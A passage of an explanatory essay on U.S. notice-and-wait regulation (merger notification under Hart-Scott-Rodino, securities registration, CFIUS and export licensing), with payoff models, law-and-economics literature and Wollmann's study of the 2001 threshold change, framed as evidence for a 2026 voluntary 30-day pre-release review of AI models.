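# What notice-and-wait rules without a veto have done to firm behavior, and what they imply for AI pre-release review

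## Notice, waiting and veto: what the terms mean and which laws have which

When two large companies in the United States agree to merge, both must notify the federal government and then wait 30 days. If the government has not demanded more documents or gone to court by then, the companies may close the deal without any official's approval. Congress created this rule in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, and it is now in the U.S. Code as *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a*. The notices go to the Federal Trade Commission and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice. Neither agency can block a merger on its own authority.

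Congress and federal regulators have used similar designs for public share offerings, foreign takeovers and exports of encryption software. The design falls between leaving firms alone and making them ask permission. A 2026 United States order on artificial intelligence uses a version of this design, with a voluntary 30-day window in which officials can examine a model before its developer releases it. The records of the older laws offer some evidence on whether such a window changes what firms attempt, build or disclose. People use "review" for arrangements with very different force, so reading those records requires care with terms.

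### The terms

A *notice* is a filing in which a firm tells a government body what it is about to do. The *waiting period*, or review window, is the fixed time the firm must then wait before it may lawfully act. Under a *notice-and-wait regime*, the firm must file a notice and may act once the waiting period ends, unless someone stops it.

Every such rule needs a *default on silence*, meaning the legal result if the reviewer does nothing before the waiting period ends. For mergers, the companies may then go ahead.

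Here, a *veto* is the reviewer's own legal power to forbid the act without first persuading a court or a higher official. A *backing power* is someone else's power to stop or punish the act, such as a judge's or the President's. The merger agencies have no veto over a closing, but they can rely on a strong backing power, since a federal judge can order the companies to hold off. The two may feel much alike to a firm planning a deal, but relying on a backing power takes the agency much more work than using a veto, because it has to spend staff and time on a case that someone else may reject.

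In a *license regime*, by contrast, the firm may not act until the government approves, so government silence blocks the firm for as long as it lasts.

Under after-the-fact liability, a firm acts without giving notice and answers for it later if someone sues. Small mergers work this way. The minimum size for a merger filing is $133.9 million, according to the law firm Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees* (2026). Below that *exemption threshold*, the companies need not file or wait, but the antitrust agencies can still challenge the deal. The economist Thomas Wollmann writes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that the 1976 act "does not affect legality, only reportability."

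Pure disclosure requires a report but no wait. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports, gives an example from its rules in *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* (2025). The maker of an ordinary encryption product may classify it without the bureau's help, ship it at once to most of the world, and send in a report. The government learns about the product but gets no time to examine it before it ships.

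### Four laws side by side

Three other American systems are comparable to merger notification. A company planning to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 77h*. Foreign buyers of American businesses file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies under the Secretary of the Treasury; its statute is the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565*. Exporters of sensitive goods and technology apply for licenses under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* rules.

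Congress set the fine for closing a merger too early at up to $10,000 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $53,088, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (2026). The fine did not rise in 2026 because the 2025 government shutdown left the White House budget office without the October price data it needed for the calculation, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. For unlicensed exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page lists both fines and prison terms. For share offerings, the U.S. Code's *Securities Act of 1933* (1934) prohibits early sales and has separate sections on civil liability, so much of the threat comes from private lawsuits.

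| | Who reviews | How long | What silence means | Who can stop the act, and by what step | Penalty for acting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department | 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer); a demand for more documents extends the wait until up to 30 days (10 for a cash tender offer) after the firms respond | The firms may close, but the agencies may still sue later | A federal court, by injunction, at an agency's request | Up to $53,088 a day |
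| Securities registration | SEC | 20 days; an amendment normally restarts the clock | The registration takes effect and sales may go ahead | The SEC, by a refusal order or stop order, and only over incomplete, false or missing disclosure | Cease-and-desist order; lawsuits by buyers |
| Foreign investment filings | CFIUS | 30 days for a short declaration; for a full notice 45 days, then up to 45 for an investigation (60 in extraordinary cases) and 15 for the President | No clearance; the deal stays open to later action | The President, by order; the committee may suspend a deal while it reviews it | Usually none, but a risk of forced sale later; a civil penalty for skipping a mandatory filing |
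| Export licenses | Bureau of Industry and Security, with the Defense, State and Energy Departments | 90 days to decide or refer to the President, with many permitted pauses | No permission; the exporter keeps waiting | The bureau, by denying the application | The greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the deal, per violation; up to 20 years in prison for willful violations |

Under each of the four laws, someone can stop the act, so none is a pure case of notice and waiting. The laws differ in who can stop it, what that person must find, and how much the reviewer can do alone in the meantime.

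### Where the power to stop sits

The merger agencies can delay a merger themselves, but they need a court to block it. Before the first 30 days end, either agency can demand more information, which extends the wait until the companies have answered and for up to 30 days beyond that. After that, only a federal district court can extend it. To prevent the closing, the agency has to allege that the merger would break the antitrust laws and ask a judge for a preliminary injunction. Under the U.S. Code, an agency's failure to act does not bar a later proceeding "at any time," so a company that waits out its 30 days has a right to close, but the merger can still be challenged afterward.

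Foreign investment review comes closer to a veto. Only the President can prohibit a deal, and he must first find that there is credible evidence the foreign buyer might act to impair national security and that other laws are not adequate to deal with the threat. Under the U.S. Code, courts cannot review those findings, so the committee that reviews deals has to persuade only the President. The committee can also suspend a deal during the review, which amounts to a temporary veto, and impose conditions on the parties. Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions since 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), and two of those orders never took full effect. Most of the work happens without a deal reaching the President. In 2024 alone, the committee attached conditions to 25 notices, and parties abandoned seven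 deals because the committee could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms.

Foreign investment review may not belong under notice-and-wait, because most filings are voluntary. A buyer who does not have to file may close without notifying CFIUS, the US committee that reviews these deals. One who files voluntarily may in principle close during the review, at some risk, unless the committee suspends the deal. A filed deal gains a *safe harbor*, or protection from later challenge, once CFIUS has finished its work on it or the President has announced that he will not act, subject to narrow exceptions such as false information in the filing. A deal that nobody files stays open to review indefinitely. Mandatory filings cover a minority of deals, chiefly some that involve critical technology or a foreign government's stake, and those fit the definition much better.

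Securities registration is hard to classify because the SEC can veto a company's disclosure but not the investment itself. After notice and a chance for a hearing, the SEC can refuse to let a plainly incomplete registration statement take effect. It can later suspend one that contains a false statement or omits a material fact. Neither step requires a court, but either order ends once the company corrects the document. A company with a hopeless business may still sell shares to anyone who wants them if its prospectus is honest. A model investor warning in the law firm Davis Polk's *IPOs and other public offerings during the government shutdown* (2025) includes the issuer's statement that no securities commission "has approved or disapproved of these securities."

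The SEC's influence is slightly greater than that, because companies ordinarily give up the default under which a registration takes effect automatically after 20 days. They add a clause to the filing, called a "delaying amendment," that stops this from happening, and then wait for the staff to declare the registration effective.

Export licensing is a true veto. The Bureau of Industry and Security sends the applicant a letter of intent to deny, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless the bureau changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter. The bureau uses this power on a minority of applications. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000 and approved 85 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Under the same rules, if the Defense, State or Energy Department fails to give a reasoned recommendation within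 30 days, the bureau treats that department as having no objection, but an exporter cannot treat the bureau's own silence as approval.

This license regime includes a few exceptions based on notice. For some more sensitive encryption products, an exporter submits technical details and may ship after 30 days unless the Bureau of Industry and Security has told it that the product is ineligible. The bureau has a veto, but the exporter may ship if it hears nothing, so a rule's drafters can decide separately who may block a product and what happens if the reviewer does not respond. The wait can last longer than 30 days because the bureau can put a request on hold to get more information, and time on hold does not count.

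A second exception is closer to a fast license than to notice-and-wait, despite the word "notified" in its name. It covers certain advanced computing chips bound for Macau or for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (2024), the exporter gives 25 days' notice. On the twenty-fifth day, the bureau's computer system issues either a confirmation number, which the exporter needs in order to ship, or an instruction to apply for a license.

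### What happens when the reviewer stops work

The legal default matters when an agency cannot act, as the government shutdown of October 2025 showed. The SEC had no staff available to declare registrations effective, but Davis Polk told clients they could still go public by filing without the delaying amendment, including a price range, waiting 20 days and then pricing the shares. The firm added that it knew of no deal team willing to launch with a substantial number of staff comments still open, or with no staff review at all, so the default alone did not determine whether companies went ahead. But a company that had already dealt with the staff's questions could lawfully proceed.

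Exporters who needed a license had no equivalent date after which they could go ahead without an answer, so the government could block an export without denying the license. Early in 2025 the new administration suspended processing of export licenses while it reviewed policy. Doug Jacobson, a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), had several clients whose licenses the bureau was holding. Transport Topics later reported that the pause lasted months.

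A legislature can also let a waiting period pause. Congress did this for foreign investment reviews, where the committee's deadlines pause during a lapse in government funding. The 25-day count for chip notices pauses then too. A fixed waiting period therefore protects a firm from an absent reviewer only if the law keeps the period running, and that provision can matter more than whether the period is 20 or 45 days.

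### Three questions in place of one

Each of these laws is backed by a court, a President or the reviewer's own order, so evidence about any one of them reflects the combined effect of the filing requirement and that backing. If companies give up certain mergers once they have to file, the filing requirement is not the only cause, because the agencies could take what they learned from the filing to a judge. The same finding might not hold for a filing that goes to an office without such backing.

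Notice, waiting and the legal powers behind them have different effects. Notice gives officials facts they might otherwise never get, and a firm may behave differently simply because someone will know what it is doing. A waiting period delays the firm and gives officials a chance to act before it does something that is hard to undo. How much the firm has to fear from either requirement depends on what officials have the power to do.

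Some of the laws make it possible to separate these effects, but never completely. Mergers just above and just below the filing threshold face the same antitrust law and the same courts, so a difference between them suggests an effect of notice and waiting combined. Voluntary foreign investment filings show what firms will do to get a safe harbor. A share offering that takes effect during a government shutdown comes close to showing the effect of waiting alone, because the reviewer is absent, although the firm can still be sued later.

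## How a waiting period could change behavior when the reviewer cannot say no

A reviewer with no veto can still affect a firm's behavior through at least five mechanisms. Each leaves different evidence, which helps tell them apart when a change, such as a fall in the number of mergers, could have several causes at once.

### Five routes

The most obvious possibility is that notice gives someone with the power to intervene time to act. Officials who learn of a merger after it closes have to ask a court to break up a working company. With 30 days' warning, they can ask for an injunction before the companies combine. *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2011) traces the 1976 merger law to this problem. The government had struggled to get injunctions before deals closed, and once the firms had mingled their assets, it was hard to restore the old market. If firms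 are responding to the threat of being blocked, we would expect them to give up projects that officials could plausibly attack and continue with the harmless ones. We would also expect them to give up fewer projects when judges become more reluctant to grant injunctions, even if the filing rules stay the same.

Waiting also costs firms money, which can give the reviewer bargaining power if the reviewer controls the length of the wait. If the law sets an unchangeable 30-day wait, a firm bears the same cost whether or not it cooperates, so the reviewer has nothing to trade. A reviewer who can pause the clock, restart it or end it early can offer a shorter wait in return for concessions. We would then expect concessions where officials control the clock, with the largest coming from firms in a hurry. Securities registration is a natural place to look for this, since issuers there agree to stop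 their own 20-day clock.

The filing may also matter because it is a dated record of what the firm planned and knew, which a plaintiff or another agency may later compare with what happened. In 2014 the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp partly on the premise that the two services' customer identifiers would be too hard to match. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) reports that this proved untrue and that the Commission fined Facebook for giving inaccurate information. If firms worry about this, they would probably spend more on drafting and disclose more risks, even when the reviewer never replies, and later complaints would probably quote the filings. A longer filing is only weak evidence of this effect, though, because lawyers can add defensive wording that discloses little.

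A review can change a firm's behavior without any threat if it finds a fault that the firm wants to fix. A reviewer who has read hundreds of filings, or who has access to intelligence reports, may know of a risk that the firm has missed. In that case, we would expect firms to follow advice that no court could enforce, and some firms to request reviews they could have skipped. But firms may also follow advice just to get the review over with, so a better sign is whether they make the same change in later projects that nobody reviews.

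Other firms will change a deal or product so that they don't have to give notice. They may lower the price slightly, split one purchase into two, or design a product to fall just under a technical limit. Cases then usually cluster just below the exemption threshold, with a gap just above it, and the cluster should move when the threshold moves. Avoidance also makes the other evidence harder to interpret, because a fall in notified deals could mean fewer deals or the same deals in a different form.

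### A payoff model with invented numbers

A small model shows how much of the effect depends on the power behind the notice. Let V be what the project is worth to the firm, d the chance that someone challenges it, s the chance that a challenge stops it, L the cost of being challenged, and w the cost of waiting. The firm's expected payoff is

V(1 − d·s) − d·L − w

The firm loses V only if a challenge to the project succeeds. It pays L if there is any challenge, successful or not, and w in every case. It goes ahead if the total is above zero. The figures below are invented, with V = 100 and L = 30.

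| Situation | d | s | w | Payoff | The firm drops projects worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Notice, with a court behind it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | −1 | 103.6 |
| Notice, with no power behind it | 0 | any | 2 | 98 | 2 |
| Notice, with only the old risk of a later challenge | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2 | 95 | 3.6 |
| Notice, with challenges that cost money but cannot stop the project | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 71 | 29 |

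Without notice, the firm expects 98.5 from the project after allowing for a small chance of losing it. Subtracting 1.5 for the expected cost of a challenge leaves 97. With notice backed by a court, the firm expects 28 after allowing for the risk of losing the project. Subtracting 27 for the expected cost of a challenge and 2 for the wait leaves −1, so the firm drops the project.

The wait accounts for only 2 of the 98 points lost, and most of the rest comes from officials noticing the project. If the chance of a challenge rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the payoff falls from 97 to 46. If instead only a challenge's chance of success rises to 0.8, the payoff is still 94.5, because officials rarely find the project.

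A d of 0.9 describes a project that officials would dislike. For a harmless project, d might be close to zero even with a court available, which would make the payoff close to 98. So the model predicts a change in the mix of projects more than a general decline.

If the reviewer gets notice but has no power to act on it, the payoff is also 98, and the firm drops only projects worth less than the wait. The firm does better than it would with no notice at all, because setting d to zero also removes the later lawsuit. That assumption fits a firm that nobody could sue anyway, or one whose filing gives it a complete safe harbor. If the risk of a later challenge remains, the payoff is 95.

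The gain from 97 to 98 has a parallel in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009), which starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. These mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages firms from entering markets and inventing things, even when their work would benefit everyone. If the state examines firms beforehand, sets safety standards, and lets compliance protect them from some or all later liability, firms may do more. A waiting period that simply runs out would not have this effect, because it does not protect firms from lawsuits.

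The model also shows how much a firm would spend to avoid the notice rule. A firm that expects a payoff of −1 under notice would spend up to 97, because it would otherwise drop the project and get nothing, while a firm that expects 95 would spend at most 2. Heavy avoidance therefore suggests that firms fear what may follow the filing, since few would spend much to avoid a short wait. Similarly, if a reviewer could lengthen the wait until it cost 10 instead of 2, the firm would give up as much as 8 in bargaining to prevent that.

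### Why lawsuits after the act may not be enough

Economists who study law have long discussed the low chance of a challenge when there is no notice. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between safety rules before an act and lawsuits after it: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

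Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into algebra. A firm that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. The socially optimal level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm that worries only about lawsuits will instead minimize x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the value of the firm's assets. A firm with assets of 40 that could cause harm of 100 and has a one-in-two chance of being sued will therefore take care as though the harm were 20.

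A safety regulator can avoid this by requiring a level of care, but in Shavell's model the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is. The best it can do is set a standard that suits the average firm, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones. Shavell therefore recommends using both regulation and liability, unless the threat of lawsuits is very weak. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would on its own, because fear of liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires.

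Notice-and-wait fits neither half of the model very well. It does not require any level of care, but it can raise q by making it easier to connect a harm with the firm that caused it, and the reviewer can learn something about h. It does not change y, so a firm that could not pay for a disaster before the waiting period still cannot pay after it, and someone would have to stop the act. Advice could still be useful in an extension of the model, where the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not, and firms that underestimate the danger take too little care. Shavell's regulator responds by raising the standard. A reviewer without that power would have to explain the danger and hope that the firm listens.

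Shavell's case for combining liability with safety regulation depends on firms escaping suit or being unable to pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) raises the main objection. It shows that liability can lead firms to take the wrong amount of care even when every victim sues and every firm can pay, because a firm may not know how much care a court will demand. If the firm can predict the standard fairly well, a little extra care greatly lowers its chance of losing in court, so the firm takes too much. If the standard is very uncertain, as with a new technology, a little extra care hardly changes that chance, so the firm takes too little. A minimum safety rule helps when the standard is very uncertain but makes things worse when it is fairly predictable.

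This is a problem for the idea that notice improves conduct by making a challenge more likely, because more exposure to a vague standard could push a firm in either direction. A reviewer who tells the firm what a court is likely to expect might do more good than one who only passes the file along. Kolstad and colleagues also suggest that rules set in advance may have to work alone where nobody could win a lawsuit, for example when a harm is too new to understand but might be catastrophic. But they mean binding rules, and a duty to wait 30 days is much weaker.

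### Looking early or looking late

The case for intervening early also depends on how hard the firm's action is to undo. In the 2011 model by Ottaviani and Wickelgren, nobody knows at first whether a merger will turn out well. An authority can block it at once, or let it happen, watch for one period, and order the firms to separate, at a cost of k, if it goes badly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a merger has a 40 percent chance of doing good worth 10 a year and a 60 percent chance of doing harm of 10 a year, over four years. On average it does harm, so an authority that could decide only once would block it. But if separating the firms costs 5, allowing the merger and undoing it after a year if it proves harmful is worth 7 to society on average, because a good merger runs for all four years and a bad one is stopped after the first. If separation costs 25, the same policy is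 worth −5, and the authority should block the merger at the start. The break-even cost is about 17.

The main advantage of a waiting period is that officials review a merger while the firms are still separate, so nothing has to be undone to keep them apart. The drawback is that officials have to judge with very little information, because in this model they can learn what a merger does only by letting it happen. Officials could not have learned how Facebook was going to run WhatsApp by reading documents for another thirty days.

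Firms also respond to the prospect of a later review. Some good mergers never happen because the authority would let the firms stay together only if the merger made them little money, which Ottaviani and Wickelgren call a chilling effect. A firm that has already merged may behave better to avoid a breakup. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook may have limited message forwarding in WhatsApp to gain goodwill. A merged firm may also integrate its businesses so that a breakup would cost more, as Facebook began to do with its platform and WhatsApp. The more easily a firm can do this, the stronger the case for an early review.

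Their authority can block a merger by itself, so the results carry over only partly to a reviewer who has to persuade a judge. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano (2013) point out in *Ex post or ex ante?* that the agency and the firms have to spend money to produce verifiable evidence, rather than just waiting for facts to arrive, and that what they can produce depends on when the review happens. In their model, review after closing is best when evidence of both the merger's benefits and its harm to competition is cheap enough to produce. In *Ex ante or Ex post?*, Tropeano (2020) lets the merging firms choose when the review happens and finds that consumers always do better on average than when review must come first. This supports voluntary filing, though it assumes that a firm that skips the early review will face a serious one later.

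### Pressure from officials who cannot stop the project

The payoff of 98 for a notice with no power behind it is probably too high, because the model leaves out publicity, repeated dealings with the reviewer, and threats from other agencies. A reviewer who cannot stop a product may still be able to tell customers that it is dangerous. A firm that expects ten more reviews, and thinks a good reputation will save it 1 on each, might give up as much as 10 on the current project. A firm may also comply with an office that has no power over it because another agency does have that power. Some of these pressures work like a challenge that can never succeed but still costs the firm 30 to fight, which lowers the payoff to 71. The firm would then drop any project worth less than 29, even without a veto or court order.

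The law professor Tim Wu defends this sort of pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011), arguing that warnings can be better than binding rules when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. He had in mind warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which officials signal that they may act. A rule written too early may be wrong and last for years, while doing nothing leaves the public with no say in how the industry takes shape. Notice-and-wait gives officials a regular occasion for such warnings, when the firm badly wants to proceed.

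One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms." The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Within a month the company agreed to stop and paid $15,000, without admitting any wrongdoing. According to Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, courts later found repeatedly that the FCC lacked authority for internet rules of this kind. A long fight would presumably have cost much more than $15,000, so the company had reason to settle even if it expected to win. But as a telephone company it also answered to the FCC on other matters, so the case is not a good test of how firms respond to a powerless reviewer.

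Brito thinks Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or start a rulemaking and abandon it later. He also objects that officials who guess wrong do damage when their threats change behavior, whether or not those threats are binding. For example, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues warning letters, it has sometimes advised government buyers not to deal with a company until it resolves the complaint. If the company sues, the agency argues that it is too early for a court to hear the case, so the company can lose its largest customer before any judge has looked at the facts. I find it hard to see Wu's answer to this, beyond asking officials to be responsible.

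 Wu's own safeguard is a list of uses that officials ought to avoid, and Brito notes that he names nobody to enforce it.

Firms that deal with the same agency year after year have even less reason to resist. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo sets out critics' complaint that agencies follow their supposedly flexible guidance rigidly and so press firms to do the same. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, collects studies in which official pressure changed firms' behavior in industries as varied as electricity, breakfast cereal and Swedish textiles. These studies probably overstate how often threats work, since a threat that a firm quietly ignores is unlikely to be studied. But many successful threats are made in private meetings and leave no record either, so nobody has a good count.

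Even public threats are hard to fight. In 2025 ABC took Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show off the air after Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, publicly pressed the network, and the show later returned. Reid (2026), in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, considers the threats plainly unlawful but finds that the law offers poor remedies against the officials who make them. The FCC has power over broadcasters, so the episode is better evidence about threats from an agency with other powers than about review alone.

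Another worry is that an agency's advice can become outdated if it relies on pressure for too long. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) compares the FCC's early handling of the internet with the FDA's handling of computerized medical devices. The FCC soon turned its warnings into binding rules, while the FDA kept relying on informal statements for about 25 years. Computers changed greatly in that time, and the FDA's advice no longer fit them.

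## Merger notification: which deals firms stop attempting

In 2001 Congress stopped requiring notice for more than half of the mergers that companies had been reporting, but it did not change which mergers are illegal. That makes merger notification the best place to look for deterrence. If companies had been avoiding certain deals because officials would learn of them in time to act, those deals should have begun to appear after the change.

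### From midnight mergers to the second request

The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibited mergers that might substantially lessen competition, but it gave officials no way to learn of them. Rival companies could merge quietly and hope that their operations would be too hard to separate by the time the government found out. Lawyers called these "midnight mergers." In 1975 Senator Philip Hart, a sponsor of the notification law, told the Senate that officials had to rely on the general and trade press, so if the *Wall Street Journal* missed a merger, they might well miss it too.

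Challenging a merger in court after it had closed was slow. Stapp (2019) recounts in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that when El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court. Even when an agency proved that a completed merger was illegal, judges often would not unwind it, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

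Under the 1976 act, the buyer and the seller each send the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department a form describing the deal, their businesses and their industry. (A federal court threw out a longer version of the form in February 2026, so the agencies are accepting the old one again.) If the deal looks worrying, the agencies agree which of them will investigate.

The companies must keep running their businesses separately during the waiting period, which is usually 30 days but shorter for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales. Three energy companies agreed to pay $5.6 million after the FTC alleged that the buyer's side had taken over much of the target's daily business before the deal closed.

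Lawyers call the demand for documents that extends the wait a "second request." The extra time starts only once the companies have substantially complied, so the length of the wait depends partly on how fast they can answer. Once the extra time runs out, only a judge can hold up the deal.

Very few deals receive a second request. In fiscal 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions, and the agencies had the legal authority to issue a second request in 1,944 of them. They opened initial investigations into 189 and issued 41 second requests, about one for every 47 eligible deals. Large deals were far more likely to receive one. Four of the 19 deals worth over $10 billion did, compared with four of the 542 worth less than $300 million.

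The agencies acted against 18 deals that year. They sued over five without a settlement and brought five other cases with settlements already agreed. Companies abandoned four more deals and restructured another four after officials raised concerns. In one of the lawsuits, a judge halted Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, and the companies abandoned the deal. It would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a particular heart valve device. In another, a judge denied the FTC's request to block the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. The agencies say the lawsuit still led the companies to sell part of a competing coatings business.

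When the waiting period runs out, the agency has not approved the deal. It may have found no problem, missed one, or had too few lawyers to pursue one. The agencies can still sue later, as they can over deals exempt from filing. Two of the 18 actions in fiscal 2025 concerned unreported deals. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Roll Up Houston* describes how the FTC sued in 2023 over a series of completed purchases of anesthesia practices, which it had not noticed because they were exempt from filing.

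### What happened when smaller deals stopped filing

Until February 1, 2001, companies generally had to report a purchase worth more than about $15 million. The threshold then rose to $50 million, and the FTC told Congress in its annual report to expect a "dramatic decline" in filings (FTC 2001).

In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change to study the effects of notification. He divided about 57,000 mergers completed between 1994 and 2011 by size. "Newly exempt" deals were big enough to require a filing before 2001 but not afterward. Large deals required one throughout. He also separated mergers between companies in the same narrow industry category, which are more likely to reduce competition, from the rest.

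Wollmann compared the years before the change with the years after it. He could not simply compare deals priced just below $50 million with deals priced just above it, because companies favor round prices. The data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million and fewer than a dozen in each narrow price band on either side. The yearly averages below come from his *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), except for the share investigated, which is calculated by simple division.

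| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notices filed | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: mergers completed | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Newly exempt deals: share investigated | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Large deals: notices filed | 1,240 | 950 |
| Large deals: mergers completed | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Large deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |
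| Large deals: share investigated | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| Blocked mergers, all sizes | 13 | 9 |

Officials could still investigate the newly exempt deals but almost entirely stopped doing so. The figure of 12 investigations a year after 2001 is partly an estimate, because Wollmann could see only the Justice Department's inquiries into unreported deals and doubled them to allow for the FTC's. The true number would have to be many times higher to erase the drop. Large deals were about as likely to be investigated as before, so the drop does not reflect a general loss of interest in mergers at the agencies.

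In the table, the number of newly exempt deals fell by a quarter and the number of large deals fell by about a sixth, as the merger boom of the late 1990s ended. Firms' choice of merger partners also changed, and measuring that change takes three comparisons.

Wollmann first compares the growth after 2001 in mergers between companies in the same industry with the growth in other mergers, counting only newly exempt deals. This removes anything that affected all small mergers alike, such as a recession or the saving on the filing fee. He then subtracts the same difference for large deals, to account for any general rise in purchases of competitors.

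One version of the test leaves out deals worth over $150 million, so that the large deals are closer in size to the small ones. Measured in logarithms, same-industry mergers rose by 0.183 relative to other mergers among newly exempt deals, compared with −0.007 among large deals, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference of 0.19 (standard error 0.04) means that the change in the law raised same-industry mergers among newly exempt deals by about 21 percent. Leaving out software companies instead gives about 25 percent.

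Wollmann's main estimate is 324 additional same-industry mergers a year. The two checks give 235 and 241, so the count is less certain than the percentage.

### Why he reads the rise as deterrence

Same-industry mergers could have increased after 2001 for two reasons. Before then, companies may have been proposing these deals and the agencies stopping them, until the agencies could no longer see them. Or companies may not have been proposing them at all.

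The counts support the second explanation. Before 2001 the agencies blocked about 13 mergers a year, of every size, and opened about 160 investigations a year into deals of the newly exempt size. They also made companies restructure some deals, but even stopping every deal they investigated would explain at most half of the 324. Wollmann concludes that essentially all of the rise came from companies responding to weaker scrutiny by attempting deals they had held back because they expected officials to fight them.

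This fits the payoff model in the previous section, which predicted that notice backed by a court would change the mix of projects more than their number. Other mergers of the same size also no longer required the form, the wait or a $45,000 fee. If those burdens had been holding back ordinary deals, newly exempt mergers as a whole should have grown faster than large ones after 2001, but they shrank a little faster. The end of the boom may have hurt small companies more and hidden some effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

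Companies may also have made deals smaller to get under the new threshold, but this could explain only a small part of the increase. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes this form of avoidance. A same-industry merger that shrank from $55 million to $49 million would look like a new small merger, even though no merger had been deterred. If companies had resized deals this way, same-industry mergers should have become less common among large deals, and they did not. The margin of error leaves room for a drop of about a tenth, or a few dozen deals a year.

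Some other event around 2001 that encouraged small companies to buy their competitors is harder to rule out. The estimate rests on a single change in the law and 72 data points (four types of merger in each of 18 years). If investors had begun to favor chains of small local businesses at about that time, the numbers would look much the same. Software was an obvious alternative explanation, since it accounts for about a tenth of the same-industry exempt deals, but the result holds when software is excluded.

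Two later studies add a little support. The 2019 study had to leave out the roughly 60 percent of mergers whose prices were never made public. Wollmann examined 73,685 of these in a follow-up and found that same-industry mergers again rose relative to other mergers after 2001, by slightly more than in the 2019 study. Without prices, he could not tell which deals were exempt, so he had no group of large deals for comparison. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries that were more and less exposed to the change over two decades. It also reports a shift toward same-industry deals and repeat buyers, although the pattern differs sharply between services and goods production. It finds a shift toward larger deals as well, which would be unexpected if the reform had mainly let small ones through.

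### What the critics say it leaves out

Stapp accepts that raising the threshold led to more mergers, but he objects to the word "stealth" because the 2019 study does not show that the additional mergers hurt anyone.

One reason is that two companies with the same four-digit industry code may sell different things or operate a thousand miles apart. Stapp cites research on 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, in which the government had to identify the market that the conspirators were rigging. In 52 of them, the official industry was at least 100 times as large as that market. So many of the companies Wollmann counted as competitors probably did not compete. This kind of error would usually make the measured difference between the two groups too small, so it does little to weaken the finding that the mix of deals changed. But it does mean that a loss of competition can't be inferred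 from the count.

Deterrence can also stop harmless deals. An investigation takes time and money even if it ends well, and the legal bills alone might be enough to stop a $20 million purchase. Some of the 324 mergers a year may have been good for customers, and companies may have avoided them before 2001 only because officials would have asked questions. Stapp raises this possibility, and the 2019 data can't settle it. Wollmann writes in the 2019 paper that his findings do not favor one threshold over another, since exemptions also save companies money and free officials for other cases.

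The dollar figures are less certain than the counts. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports that the change affected over $50 billion of output in ten years. One way to reach roughly that figure is to multiply 324 mergers a year by ten years and by the average target's revenue of $15.4 million. Wollmann's other method starts from an estimated $9 billion a year in additional deals, but that estimate has a standard error of about $42 billion, so it adds little support.

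### Dialysis clinics

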